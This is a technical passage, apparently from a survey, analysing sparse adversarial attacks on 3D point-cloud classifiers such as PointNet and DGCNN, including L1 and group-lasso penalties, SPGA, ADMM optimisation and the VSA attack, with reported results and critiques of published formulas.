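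The weights fit poorly with the printed definition of $F$ as a probability. If $F$ were a probability, the loss could never exceed 1, while 36 fully selected points would add a penalty of 5.4. Leaving the cloud unchanged would score better than any attack that fully selects seven or more points. The program probably used raw class scores, which have no upper limit, as Xiang and colleagues did. Anyone reimplementing the attack from the formulas needs to know which was used, because it changes how strong a weight of 0.15 is relative to the loss.

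### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

A penalty on $a$ is useful for choosing points only if it sets most entries to exactly zero. A problem with one variable shows why an L1 penalty can do this and a squared L2 penalty cannot. Suppose the rest of the objective would like a variable $\alpha$ to equal some positive number $\beta$. *Sparse Modeling* compares the two problems

$$\min_\alpha\ \tfrac12(\beta-\alpha)^2+\lambda|\alpha|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\alpha\ \tfrac12(\beta-\alpha)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\alpha^2$$

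The L1 problem has the solution $\max(\beta-\lambda,\,0)$, and the squared L2 problem has the solution $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) explains the difference by the slope of each penalty. The L1 penalty has the same slope $\lambda$ at every positive $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ becomes exactly zero whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\lambda$. The squared penalty has slope $\lambda\alpha$, which decreases as $\alpha$ approaches zero, so it shrinks $\alpha$ without making it exactly zero.

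The table gives the solutions for $\lambda=0.15$. The last column adds a true count, which charges 0.15 for any non-zero value.

| Preferred value $\beta$ | L1 penalty | Squared L2 penalty | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.870 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.435 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.087 | 0 |

The squared penalty would need a weight of 99 to reduce the last value to 0.001, and that weight would also reduce the first value to 0.01. The L1 penalty also differs from the count, because it lowers every value it keeps by 0.15, whereas the count leaves kept values unchanged. In addition, only one of the two keeps the value in the middle row.

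With two variables, the same effect can be seen geometrically. The points with $|x|+|y|\le1$ form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one variable is zero. *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) gives the position of these corners as the usual reason for calling the L1 norm sparsity-inducing. For example, the point of the diamond nearest to (1.5, 0.3) is the corner (1, 0), while the nearest point on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin is about (0.98, 0.20), where both variables are non-zero.

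In the attack, the variables $a_i$ never go below zero, so the penalty is a plain sum with a constant slope of 0.15. This slope and the lower limit at zero together produce the exact zeros.

The one-variable result only partly carries over to larger problems. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* notes that a smaller L1 norm need not mean fewer non-zero entries, and that raising the penalty's weight occasionally makes a solution denser. Both effects can occur even in a linear model with a squared error. A neural network's loss is less regular, and in Kim and colleagues' objective the penalised variable also multiplies another unknown.

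### Shrinking the selection while keeping the move

That multiplication opens a loophole. The following analysis derives from the printed formulas and does not come from the paper.

The classifier and the distance term depend only on the product $a_ie_i$. Halving $a_i$ and doubling $e_i$ leaves the altered point exactly where it was, so the distance and the loss stay the same, but the penalty on that point falls by half. For a point that moves by 0.02:

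| $a_i$ | Length of $e_i$ | Actual move | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.00015 |

No term in the objective limits $e_i$ alone, so an optimiser could move all 1,024 points and still make the total penalty arbitrarily small. The lowest value that the relaxed objective can approach is therefore the same as it would be without the penalty on the number of points. The original problem doesn't have this flaw, because its selection variables must be 0 or 1 and cannot shrink.

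No solution with a selected point is a local minimum, because slightly decreasing that point's $a_i$ and slightly increasing its $e_i$ lowers the objective. The only possible local minima have every $a_i$ at zero, which leaves the cloud unmodified, so the optimiser can pass through successful attacks but not settle at one.

This problem is well known in dictionary learning, which represents each signal as a combination of a few vectors and learns both the vectors and their coefficients. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) notes that scaling the vectors up and the coefficients down can always lower an L1 criterion, so the scale must be constrained. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) likewise notes that if the vectors may have any length, the coefficients can be arbitrarily small and the problem becomes trivial. The standard remedy is an upper bound on the length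 of each vector.

The same remedy would work here. If no $e_i$ may be longer than $\varepsilon$, a point that moves by $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ needs an $a_i$ of at least $\lVert\delta_i\rVert/\varepsilon$. The cheapest way to produce a given set of moves then costs

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\varepsilon}\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert$$

This group penalty is the sum of the points' displacement lengths, and it can push a point's entire displacement to zero. However, it depends on how far each point moves, so a point that moves half the permitted distance adds half as much to the penalty as one that moves the full distance.

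A second remedy is to penalise both factors. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) writes each regression coefficient as a product of two numbers. The fit to the data depends only on the product, so penalising the squares of both numbers is equivalent to putting an L1 penalty on the coefficient. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) extends the idea to groups that share one factor, which is the structure of $a_ie_i$. For a given move, the minimum of $a_i^2+\lVert e_i\rVert^2$ is twice the move's length. A move of length 0.04, for example, has a minimum of 0.08, reached when $a_i$ and $\lVert e_i\rVert$ both equal 0.2. Making one factor very small no longer avoids the penalty, because the other factor must then be large.

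### What keeps the attack sparse in practice

Kim and colleagues' attack nevertheless changed only 36 points of a ModelNet40 object on average, compared with 536 without the penalty on the count. Since the penalty works in their program, something must stop the optimiser from using the loophole.

The starting values probably help, because a selected point begins with $a_i$ close to 1. If its move $e_i$ begins near zero, the optimiser starts far from the region where $a_i$ is tiny and $e_i$ is huge. An $a_i$ that starts at 0.0001 is unlikely to stay positive. A single step of ordinary size takes it below zero, and the lower limit resets it to exactly zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to $e_i$ is then also zero, because it is multiplied by $a_i$. The point can return only if $e_i\cdot g_i$ falls below −0.15. The random start may therefore rule out around half of the cloud very early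 in the search.

Step size also affects which points are selected. Suppose each variable moves by about 0.01 per step and a point needs a displacement of 0.02 along one axis. While $a_i$ is large, $e_i$ can easily grow fast enough to offset its decline. But when $a_i$ drops from 0.05 to 0.04, $e_i$ has to grow from 0.4 to 0.5, which takes ten steps while $a_i$ takes one. The displacement shrinks, and either the point drops out or the rising loss pushes $a_i$ back up. Points whose moves contribute little drop out and stay at zero. With 250 steps of 0.01, no coordinate of $e_i$ can grow beyond about 2.5, so the step count also loosely limits the displacement.

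That account assumes steps of a fixed size, but the printed update rule subtracts 0.01 times the gradient, so the penalty lowers $a_i$ by only 0.0015 per step, or 0.375 over the whole run. Unless the other terms also pushed it down, a point that starts at 0.9999 would end at about 0.62, and hundreds of points would remain selected. The paper also mentions the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, although the sentence may refer to training the classifier. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size and would bring $a_i$ from 0.9999 to zero in about 100 steps, which fits the reported results much better.

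Rounding can also change how far a point moves. During the search, a point with $a_i=0.5$ and a move $e_i$ of length 0.04 travels 0.02. If the program follows the printed rule, the final cloud moves that point by the full 0.04, which the optimiser never tested. Keeping the product $a_ie_i$ would avoid this change. However, the rounding rule does keep the reported count accurate, since a point with a tiny but non-zero $a_i$ still counts as one point.

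The sparsity of this attack thus depends on its starting values and step rule as well as on the penalty. More steps or a different optimiser could change the number of points even with the same weights. Anyone who reimplements the attack should report all of these settings, and may get a count other than 36 even if both programs are correct.

### Results on PointNet

On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet on 89.38% of objects. Kim and colleagues compared it with several other attacks, which they reran themselves. Two of these were not designed to be hard to notice: the "adversarial sink", which pulls points towards a chosen position, and "adversarial sticks", which rearrange points into thin rods on the object.

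| Attack | Success rate | Mean points changed | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 89.38% | 36 | 0.000155 | 0.0188 |
| Dense attack of Xiang and colleagues | 85.9% | 967 | 0.000177 | 0.0238 |
| Adversarial sink | 88.3% | 1,024 | 0.00765 | 0.192 |
| Adversarial sticks | 83.7% | 210 | 0.00493 | 0.149 |
| Points with high saliency, moved | 58.39% | 424 | 0.000752 | 0.00248 |
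| Critical points, moved | 18.99% | 50 | 0.000115 | 0.00939 |

The sparse attack beats the dense one in every column. Its Chamfer distance is only slightly lower, so the total gap between the clouds is similar for both attacks, but the sparse attack concentrates that gap on far fewer points. Its average gap per changed point is about 0.0044, compared with 0.0002 for the dense attack.

The comparison with rankings is less fair. The high-saliency points were at most 0.0025 from the original cloud on average, and the figure for the rerun with randomly chosen points was almost the same. Kim and colleagues' points were up to 0.0188 away, more than seven times as far. An attack that is allowed to move each point further needs fewer points, so some of the difference between 424 and 36 points comes from distance rather than better selection.

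Switching off one penalty at a time shows how strongly the two budgets trade against each other:

| Penalties in use | Success rate | Mean points moved | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and Hausdorff distance | 89.38% | 36 | 0.0188 |
| Hausdorff distance only | 99.67% | 536 | 0.0458 |
| Count only | 98.53% | 6 | 0.361 |
| Count and Chamfer distance | 98.35% | 42 | 0.0903 |

With no penalty on distance, six points were enough, but at least one of them typically ended up more than a third of a unit from the object. The attack in the second row penalises only distance, so its Hausdorff distance should be no larger than the first row's, yet it is more than twice as large. The optimiser evidently stopped well short of the minimum in this run. A likely reason is that the gradient of Hausdorff distance acts only on the single farthest point at each step, and 250 steps are too few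 to pull in hundreds of moving points.

Chamfer distance gave a higher success rate but also produced more distant outliers. It divides each gap by the number of points, so at a weight of 50, a single point displaced by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.005 under Chamfer distance and 5 under Hausdorff distance. At equal weights, the Chamfer penalty therefore barely restrains an attack that moves only a few points.

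Kim and colleagues observed that clouds with a Hausdorff distance above 0.01 often contain obvious outliers. Their average distance on ModelNet40 is nearly twice that. They describe the altered clouds as hard to tell from ordinary noise, but they did not test this with human viewers and recommend such a study for future work. Removing outliers also restores many of the correct labels.

Moving points required changing fewer points than deleting them. In Kim and colleagues' rerun of Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack, deleting critical points fooled PointNet on 95.05% of objects and took 107 points on average, three times as many as moving them. Deleting 400 high-saliency points fooled it on 82.11%.

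On ScanObjectNN objects with background, the attack succeeded on 91.72% with an average of 34 points. On the variants that also shift, rotate or rescale the box around the object, success rates ranged from 90.58% to 94.04%, and the average fell as low as 27 points. Even without an attack, PointNet is less accurate on the hardest of these variants, so its correct predictions there may have smaller margins for the attack to overcome.

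### Starting selections and critical points

Because the outcome depends on the start, Kim and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the initially selected points, using PointNet and ScanObjectNN.

| Initially selected | Success rate | Mean points moved | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points | 88.04% | 29 | 0.00828 |
| Random points | 90.16% | 37 | 0.00988 |
| All points | 91.12% | 60 | 0.00871 |

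Starting with every point selected produced a final set twice as large as starting from the critical set, but raised the success rate by only three percentage points. An optimiser that reliably found the smallest set would end with a similar number of points from all three starts. The random start is the method used in the main experiment, where it had a 91.72% success rate with 34 points, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise.

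Kim and colleagues prefer the random start, partly because the critical start has a much larger reported Chamfer distance, 0.000953 against 0.000109. The 0.000953 is probably a misprint, because if 29 of 1,024 points each stray by at most 0.00828, the Chamfer distance cannot exceed about 0.00023. If the correct value is 0.0000953, the critical start would have the smallest distance on both measures as well as the fewest points. The random start's one clear advantage would then be that it also works on networks without critical points.

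About half of the points that the attack chose from a random start were critical points, and about 80% were critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. The 50% is probably above chance, because Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that roughly a quarter of the points in a 2,048-point cloud were critical, though the share in a smaller cloud may be somewhat higher. The 80% might be no better than chance, because if a cloud of 1,024 points has 250 critical points, their five nearest neighbours could cover the entire cloud.

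The overlap shows that a point need not be critical to be chosen. Half of the chosen points supplied no maximum before the attack moved them, which fits the earlier observation that moving a point can raise a feature above its current maximum. This also helps explain why moving only critical points worked so poorly.

### Adding points instead of moving them

The attack can also use the same objective to choose points to add. It first copies $K$ randomly chosen points of the cloud. It fixes $a_i=0$ for the original points, so they cannot move, and starts $a_i$ for each copy at 0.0001 or 0.9999. The optimiser then moves the copies, incurring a penalty for each one it selects. The final cloud contains the original points and the selected copies.

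Against PointNet, this version succeeded with 38 added points on 89.01% of ModelNet40 objects and 90.44% of ScanObjectNN objects. Xiang and colleagues' point-adding attack, when rerun, used 200 points and succeeded on 73.59% and 69.26%, respectively.

An attack that adds points needs almost exactly as many as one that moves them. In the basic PointNet, adding a point can only raise the pooled maxima, while moving a point can also lower the maxima it used to supply. The similar counts suggest that both attacks succeed mainly by raising maxima, and that removing a point from its old position contributes little.

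### Other networks

Kim and colleagues also ran the point-moving attack on four networks that combine information from several points. Among them are SpiderCNN, which applies convolution filters to neighbourhoods, and PointASNL, which adjusts its sampled points to cope with outliers.

| Network | ModelNet40: success rate | ModelNet40: points | ScanObjectNN: success rate | ScanObjectNN: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
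| PointNet | 89.38% | 36 | 91.72% | 34 |
| PointNet++ | 88.76% | 59 | 94.05% | 50 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.92% | 57 | 86.27% | 57 |
| PointASNL | 72.16% | 45 | 55.88% | 47 |
| DGCNN | 62.16% | 107 | 66.46% | 103 |

More than a third of the attacks on DGCNN failed, even though they used about three times as many points as those on PointNet. Kim and colleagues call DGCNN the most robust of the five models, which is true by both measures on ModelNet40. On ScanObjectNN, however, attacks succeeded less often against PointASNL than against DGCNN.

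These figures measure resistance to one attack with one set of penalty weights. PointNet was the main test network, and weights that suit it may be too strict for DGCNN. Tan and Kotthaus later fooled DGCNN on 90.9% of objects by moving a single point, without penalizing the distance it moved. DGCNN is therefore hard to fool by moving a few points a short distance, but moving one point a long distance is usually enough.

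The altered clouds seldom fooled a network other than the one attacked. On ModelNet40, clouds made against PointNet fooled PointNet++ in 7.68% of cases, and clouds made against PointNet++ fooled PointNet in 25.66%. The misclassification loss partly explains this, because it drops to zero once a wrong class scores as high as the correct one, and the two penalties then pull the cloud back towards its original shape. The altered cloud therefore tends to lie just across the boundary between two classes, and that boundary is in a slightly different place in another network.

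## L2 penalties on groups of points

An attack avoids the loophole in Kim and colleagues' objective if it penalises the displacements directly instead of using selection variables. The penalty must be able to reduce a point's whole displacement to zero, and the usual way to do this is to treat the displacement's three coordinates as a group and penalise the group's L2 norm.

### Why a point's coordinates belong together

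An L1 penalty on individual coordinates can set a point's movement along the x-axis to zero but leave its movement along y and z. The point still moves, so the attack changes just as many points. The penalty also depends on the object's orientation. It is 0.05 for a move of length 0.05 along one axis, but 0.087 for a move of the same length along the diagonal between all three axes.

The group penalty uses Euclidean lengths, which do not depend on the direction of the axes:

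$$\lambda\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$$

*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) describes this penalty as an L1 norm applied to the list of the groups' L2 norms. It therefore pushes whole groups to zero, but does not favour zeros within a group. Statisticians call the same penalty the "group lasso" and use it to select sets of variables in regression. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) points out that if a group stays in the model, all its entries are non-zero. This is harmless when each group is a single point, since moving a point along three axes uses no more of the point budget than moving it along one.

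The displacement lengths must not be squared, because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks to zero as the displacement does. With the unsquared penalty, a point can stay exactly in place as long as the gradient of the remaining objective with respect to its coordinates has length at most $\lambda$. Simple rankings also use this gradient length to choose points, but they usually measure it on the original cloud, whereas the condition here applies after the other points have moved.

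Dividing the coordinates into groups matters as much as leaving the L2 norm unsquared. Xiang and colleagues' dense attack also uses an unsquared L2 norm, but treats all the coordinates in the cloud as one group, so the penalty does little to keep individual points in place.

### Block shrinkage

Suppose the rest of the attack proposes a displacement $c$ for one group. The penalised displacement $\alpha$ solves

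$$\min_\alpha\ \tfrac12\lVert\alpha-c\rVert^2+t\lVert\alpha\rVert$$

where $t$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, derives the solution in a few steps. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to $c$ points in the same direction, so $\alpha=\gamma c$ for some $\gamma\ge0$. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac12(\gamma-1)^2\lVert c\rVert^2+t\gamma\lVert c\rVert$$

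Its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is zero at $\gamma=1-t/\lVert c\rVert$. If $c$ is shorter than $t$, this value is negative, and the best permitted choice is $\gamma=0$. The result is block shrinkage:

$$\alpha=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{t}{\lVert c\rVert}\right)c$$

With $t=0.035$, it keeps one of these two displacements and removes the other:

| Proposed displacement | Length | Factor | Result |
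|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.03, 0.06) | 0.07 | 0.5 | (0.01, 0.015, 0.03) |
| (0.01, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The first point keeps its direction but moves 0.035 less. For the second, $1-0.035/0.03$ is negative, so the point stays where it was. A squared penalty of the same strength would multiply both displacements by 0.966. For a group with one coordinate, block shrinkage is the same as L1 shrinkage.

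The optimiser has to apply the shrinkage formula explicitly. If it treats the slope of the penalty as an ordinary gradient, it tends to jump back and forth across zero. For example, a step of 0.01 turns a displacement of 0.004 into one of 0.006 in the opposite direction. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* notes that methods that treat the penalty this way usually give solutions that are not sparse. Proximal methods instead take a gradient step on the loss and then apply the formula.

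### Groups of pixels

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, applied the group penalty to images. They slid a square mask across the image and treated the pixels under each mask position as a group. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, their attack changed 487 values on average. The dense attack of Carlini and Wagner, a standard method for images, changed 2,956. Both attacks always succeeded, and their L2 norms were almost equal, at 0.353 and 0.347. The largest change to a single value was 0.050 in the sparse attack and 0.036 in the dense one.

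Removing the smallest changes from a finished dense attack doesn't work nearly as well. When Xu and colleagues did this until it changed as few values as their own attack, only 6.7% of the altered images still fooled the network. The small changes evidently matter in combination, so the optimiser has to choose the groups while it is still adjusting the changes.

### From points to blocks of space

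*Shape Prior Guided Attack* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to point clouds. Its attack, SPGA, also uses groups larger than a single point.

SPGA first places the cloud in a three-dimensional grid to speed up the search. It surrounds each point with a unit cube and adds an extra point at the centre of each of the six faces. Each extra point's trilinear weight is the product, over the three axes, of one minus its distance from the original point along that axis. A face centre is half a unit away along one axis and level with the point along the other two, so its weight is always 0.5. Under the printed formula, the six weights therefore add up to 3 for every point and do not depend on its surroundings. The usual trilinear scheme spreads a point over the eight corners of a fixed grid cell, with weights that depend on its position in the cell, and the program may do something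 similar. Shi and colleagues state that the grid affects only the speed of the attack, but they report no experiment without it.

A "spatial logical block" of $l\times l\times C$ cells then slides through a box fitted around the object. Each position of the block defines a group containing the displacements of all the adversarial points inside it. The group penalty is

$$\Phi(\delta)=\sum_b\lVert\delta_b\rVert_2$$

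where $\delta_b$ lists every displacement in block $b$. If a block contains nine points, its group has 27 coordinates.

### The objective

For an original cloud $X_0$ and a target label $t'$, SPGA solves

$$\min_\delta\ L(X_0+\delta,t')+\alpha L_{dis}+\beta\,\Phi(\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The first term is the misclassification loss that Xiang and colleagues used, with an optional margin by which the target class must lead. $L_{dis}$ combines a target loss and a structure loss, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The target loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the target label, so the objective rewards reaching that label twice. The structure loss is

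$$L_{ls}=\sum_i\sum_{r\in N(i)}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_r\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the displacement of point $i$ and $N(i)$ contains its six face-centre neighbours. It is zero if a point and its neighbours all move together. If the point moves by 0.05 and its neighbours stay in place, it is $6\times0.0025=0.015$.

Shi and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. If only one point in a block moves, and it moves by 0.05, it therefore adds 0.025 through the group penalty and about 0.005 through the structure loss. For moves this small, disturbing an untouched block is penalized more than moving points unevenly.

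The constraint limits the change in each coordinate to $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues do not report $\varepsilon$, the grid size or the block size. Their objective covers only moved points and targeted attacks, but their experiments also include added points, deleted points and untargeted attacks.

### Splitting the problem

Each part of this objective requires a different step: a gradient step for the network's loss, block shrinkage for the group penalty, and clipping for the limit on each coordinate. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each part its own copy of the displacements and gradually makes the copies agree. Shi and colleagues call their version Fast Optimization for Attacking (FOFA). It closely follows Xu and colleagues' method for attacking images, and Xu and colleagues write out more of the steps.

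| Copy | Part of the objective | Update |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | Group penalty | Block shrinkage with $t=\beta/d$ |
| $z$ | Limit on each coordinate | Clip to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ |
| $\delta$ | Target and structure losses | Reduce $\alpha L_{dis}$ while staying close to $x$ |
| $x$ | Misclassification loss | Combine the copies and take a gradient step |

The number $d$ sets the price of disagreement between the copies. Multipliers $o$, $p$ and $q$ record how far $\delta$, $z$ and $y$ have differed from $x$ in earlier rounds. For the group penalty, the method computes $c=x-q/d$ and shrinks each block of it:

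$$y_b=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,\lVert c_b\rVert}\right)c_b$$

It then replaces the misclassification loss with a straight-line approximation around the current $x$, which gives

$$x_{new}=\frac{\mu x+d(\delta+z+y)+o+p+q-\nabla L(X_0+x)}{\mu+3d}$$

where $\mu$ limits how far $x$ can move in one round. If $\mu=d$ and the multipliers are zero, the new $x$ is the average of the old $x$ and the three other copies, minus a small gradient step. Finally, each multiplier increases by $d$ times the remaining difference, for example $d(y-x_{new})$ for $q$.

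Shi and colleagues print a different formula for $x$, with the quantities used to compute the updated copies, such as $c$, in place of the copies themselves. If a program followed it literally, the shrunken blocks could affect $x$ only through the multipliers. Xu and colleagues' closed formula contains the same slip, directly after a correct statement of the problem, so the error probably came from their paper.

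The update for $\delta$ has a more serious problem. Shi and colleagues state that their method solves each part exactly. This is true of Xu and colleagues' method, where the distortion term is a squared L2 norm and the solution rescales a known vector. In SPGA, $L_{dis}$ also contains the cross-entropy of the network's output, so the update has no such closed-form solution. The program must either approximate this step or leave the target loss out of it.

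The formula for $y$ is exact only if the blocks do not overlap. SPGA's blocks advance by an adjustable step along two axes, but the printed count of positions implies a step of one cell along the third. Blocks therefore overlap if they span more than one cell along that axis but less than the whole grid. Xu and colleagues handle overlaps by giving every group its own copy of the variables, but SPGA's formulas include no such copies. The copies take far more memory, and Xu and colleagues' overlapping groups also gave less sparse results on CIFAR-10, with 562 changed values instead of 487.

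The copies $x$ and $y$ agree exactly only in the limit. After a finite number of rounds, $y$ contains exact zeros where $x$ may still contain tiny displacements, so the number of changed points can depend on which copy the program uses for the final cloud. Xu and colleagues also describe a refinement that sets small changes to zero, holds them there and optimises the remaining changes again without the group penalty. This removes the shortening that block shrinkage imposes on the groups it keeps.

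### Few blocks or few points

SPGA's penalty favours solutions that change few blocks of space, but those solutions may still change many points. For example, it favours moving nine points in one block by 0.03 each over moving three points, each in a different block, by 0.06.

| Measure | Nine points in one block | Three points in three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed points | 9 | 3 |
| Sum of point lengths | 0.27 | 0.18 |
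| Sum of block lengths | 0.09 | 0.18 |

SPGA's penalty is lower for the first attack, because the L2 norm of a block's perturbation grows only with the square root of the number of points that move equally far. The second attack would score lower under a count of moved points or a group penalty that treats each point as its own group.

Once a block has changed, moving more points in it adds little to the penalty. In the nine-point block, moving a tenth point by 0.01 raises the penalty by about 0.0006, compared with 0.01 for the same move in an untouched block. The group penalty therefore does not promote sparsity within a changed block.

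The difference would shrink if most blocks contained a single point. Neighboring points are about 0.08 apart when 2,048 of them are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, so blocks much smaller than that would behave almost like separate points. Shi and colleagues' pictures show scattered changes instead of dense patches, which would be consistent with small blocks.

Friedman and colleagues get sparsity at both levels by adding a second penalty on the individual entries within each group. For a point cloud, this would mean penalising the length of each point's displacement as well as the length of each block. If the blocks do not overlap, the combined step is just block shrinkage applied to every point and then to every block. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* gives this result for groups nested inside one another. SPGA does not include the per-point penalty.

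Later attacks on images count groups more directly. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses a binary variable for each group, much as Kim and colleagues do for each point. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth approximation of the count and allows groups to overlap.

### Results

Shi and colleagues tested SPGA on ModelNet40 objects with 2,048 points each, twice the usual number, and on 3D versions of handwritten digits with about 20,000 points. They report a 100% success rate for any target label. Accuracy fell close to zero at about 90 changed points on ModelNet40 and about 100 on the digits. Adding random noise points had little effect on either dataset.

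For untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, they report the following average "perturbation budgets". 3D-Adv is their name for Xiang and colleagues' attack.

| Classifier | 3D-Adv | SPGA with another optimiser | SPGA with FOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 7.64% | 4.82% | 4.36% |
| PointNet++ | 6.21% | 4.65% | 4.12% |
| DGCNN | 7.38% | 4.43% | 3.85% |

FOFA also reduced the time per example by about 24%, from 23.87 to 18.09 seconds. Shi and colleagues do not name the optimiser it replaced, so the gain may be due as much to that optimiser being slow as to FOFA being fast.

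DGCNN has the lowest budget of the three, whereas Kim and colleagues' attack needed the most points for it. One possible reason is that moving a whole block disturbs many of the neighbourhoods from which DGCNN computes its features. SPGA may also have moved its points further. *Less Is More* (2025) notes that sparse attacks commonly need larger moves per point, but Shi and colleagues give no Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance or average displacement, so their numbers describe at most a point budget.

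The altered clouds also fooled other networks more often than Kim and colleagues' clouds did. Between PointNet and PointNet++, the success rates were 41.3% in one direction and 23.2% in the other, compared with 27.6% and 18.4% for the best earlier attacks that Shi and colleagues list. SPGA did better in four of the six pairings among PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and worse in the two between PointNet++ and DGCNN.

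### What the budget measures

Shi and colleagues do not formally define the perturbation budget. They say in the introduction that it will not exceed 5% of the number of initial points, which suggests that it measures the share of points changed. SPGA's figure of 4.36% would then mean about 89 of 2,048 points. The accuracy curve approaches zero at about 90 points, so this interpretation is probably correct. However, the objective contains no 5% limit, and a penalty alone cannot guarantee that the attack stays within it.

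The same interpretation does not fit 3D-Adv. A budget of 7.64% would be about 156 of 2,048 points, but when Kim and colleagues reran the version that moves points, they counted 967 changed points out of 1,024, or 94%. Differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Shi and colleagues may have used the version that adds points. In the original experiments, it added an average of 51 or 88 points, depending on the distance penalty. The reported 7.64% lies between these figures, which are 5.0% and 8.6% of a 1,024-point cloud. Or they may have ignored moves below some threshold, as Xiang and colleagues did when counting added points. Either choice would be reasonable, but the result could not be compared fairly with a strict count of moved points. The fall from 7.64% to 4.36% is therefore weak evidence that the block penalty made the attack sparser.

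Kim and colleagues' attack would have been the most informative comparison, but Shi and colleagues left it out because its code was not public. They could have built an approximate version from the published formulas. The separate results are hard to compare because the point clouds differ in size. Kim and colleagues' 36 points are 3.5% of PointNet's input, while SPGA's 89 points are a similar share of a larger cloud but two and a half times as many. For PointNet, the number of points probably matters more than the share, since a single point can supply the maximum for a feature however many other points the cloud contains.

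## Attacks with a fixed limit on points and distance

With a fixed limit, the experimenter sets the point budget and the distance budget in advance, then measures how many objects the attack can cause the model to misclassify within them. A penalty discourages changing points but doesn't cap their number, so a count such as the 36 points reported by Kim and colleagues depends on the chosen penalty weights.

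Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, write a dense attack in both forms:

$$\max_\delta\ J(x+\delta)-\lambda D(x+\delta,x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\delta\ J(x+\delta)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ H(x+\delta,S)\le\tau$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and $S$ is the object's surface, which the attack approximates with a mesh of triangles. Unlike the weight $\lambda$, the limit $\tau$ has a direct geometric meaning as the greatest distance allowed between a point and the surface. After each gradient step, the attack projects any point beyond that distance back to the nearest permitted position. This version does not limit how many points can move.

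### At most n points, each within ε

Arya, Naderi and Kasaei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications*, limit both quantities. Their variable step-size attack (VSA) leaves the original cloud $X$ in place and adds a set of new points $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ F(X\cup\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad D_H(X\cup\delta,X)\le\varepsilon,\quad|\delta|\le n$$

The attack is untargeted, and $F$ is the classifier's loss. Because VSA only adds points, the limit on the two-way Hausdorff distance $D_H$ requires each added point to lie within $\varepsilon$ of some original point. The permitted region is the union of 1,024 balls of radius $\varepsilon$, one around each original point.

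This objective does not reward the attack for staying below its limits. VSA always adds all $n$ points, even if some contribute nothing. A success with 100 points shows that 100 are enough for that object, but finding the smallest sufficient number would require rerunning the attack with smaller budgets.

### How the algorithm works

VSA computes the loss gradient for every original point and copies the $n$ points with the longest gradients. It then repeats the following steps, 500 times in the main experiments:

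1. Set the step size $\alpha$, which decreases during the run.
2. Move each added point $p$ with a non-zero gradient $g$ to $p+\alpha\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Move each added point with a zero gradient by $\alpha$ in a random direction.
4. If an added point is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its nearest original point $q$, pull it back to $q+\varepsilon\,(p-q)/\lVert p-q\rVert$.

Dividing by the gradient's length makes every point move the same distance, however weakly it affects the loss. The random moves are useful in PointNet, where points that are not critical usually have zero gradients and would otherwise never move. A copy can have a zero gradient at the start, because it ties with its original for every maximum and the software may assign the whole gradient to the original.

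The last step is an exact projection because all the balls have the same radius, so the nearest permitted position is always in the ball around the nearest original point.

The printed formula for the step size is

$$\alpha=\alpha_{init}+\frac{\alpha_{final}-\alpha_{init}}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of steps. It lacks the iteration number $i$, so it gives the same value every time. With 100 points and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the step size would stay at 0.0998. Arya and colleagues describe a gradual reduction, so they evidently intended

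$$\alpha_i=\alpha_{init}+\frac{i}{M}\,(\alpha_{final}-\alpha_{init})$$

This schedule reduces the step size linearly from 0.1 to the smaller of $0.5/n$ and $\varepsilon/2$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the final step is 0.02 for 25 points and 0.005 for 100. Arya and colleagues keep the steps larger when the budget allows fewer points, because a few points initially cover little of the surface and need more time to move across it.

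The first steps are long compared with the cloud's spacing, since an original point is on average about 0.05 from its nearest neighbour. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and an added point moves 0.1 straight out from the surface, projection pulls it halfway back. But a point that moves 0.1 along the surface will often land near another original point and can stay there. Long steps thus let the added points jump from one part of the object to another.

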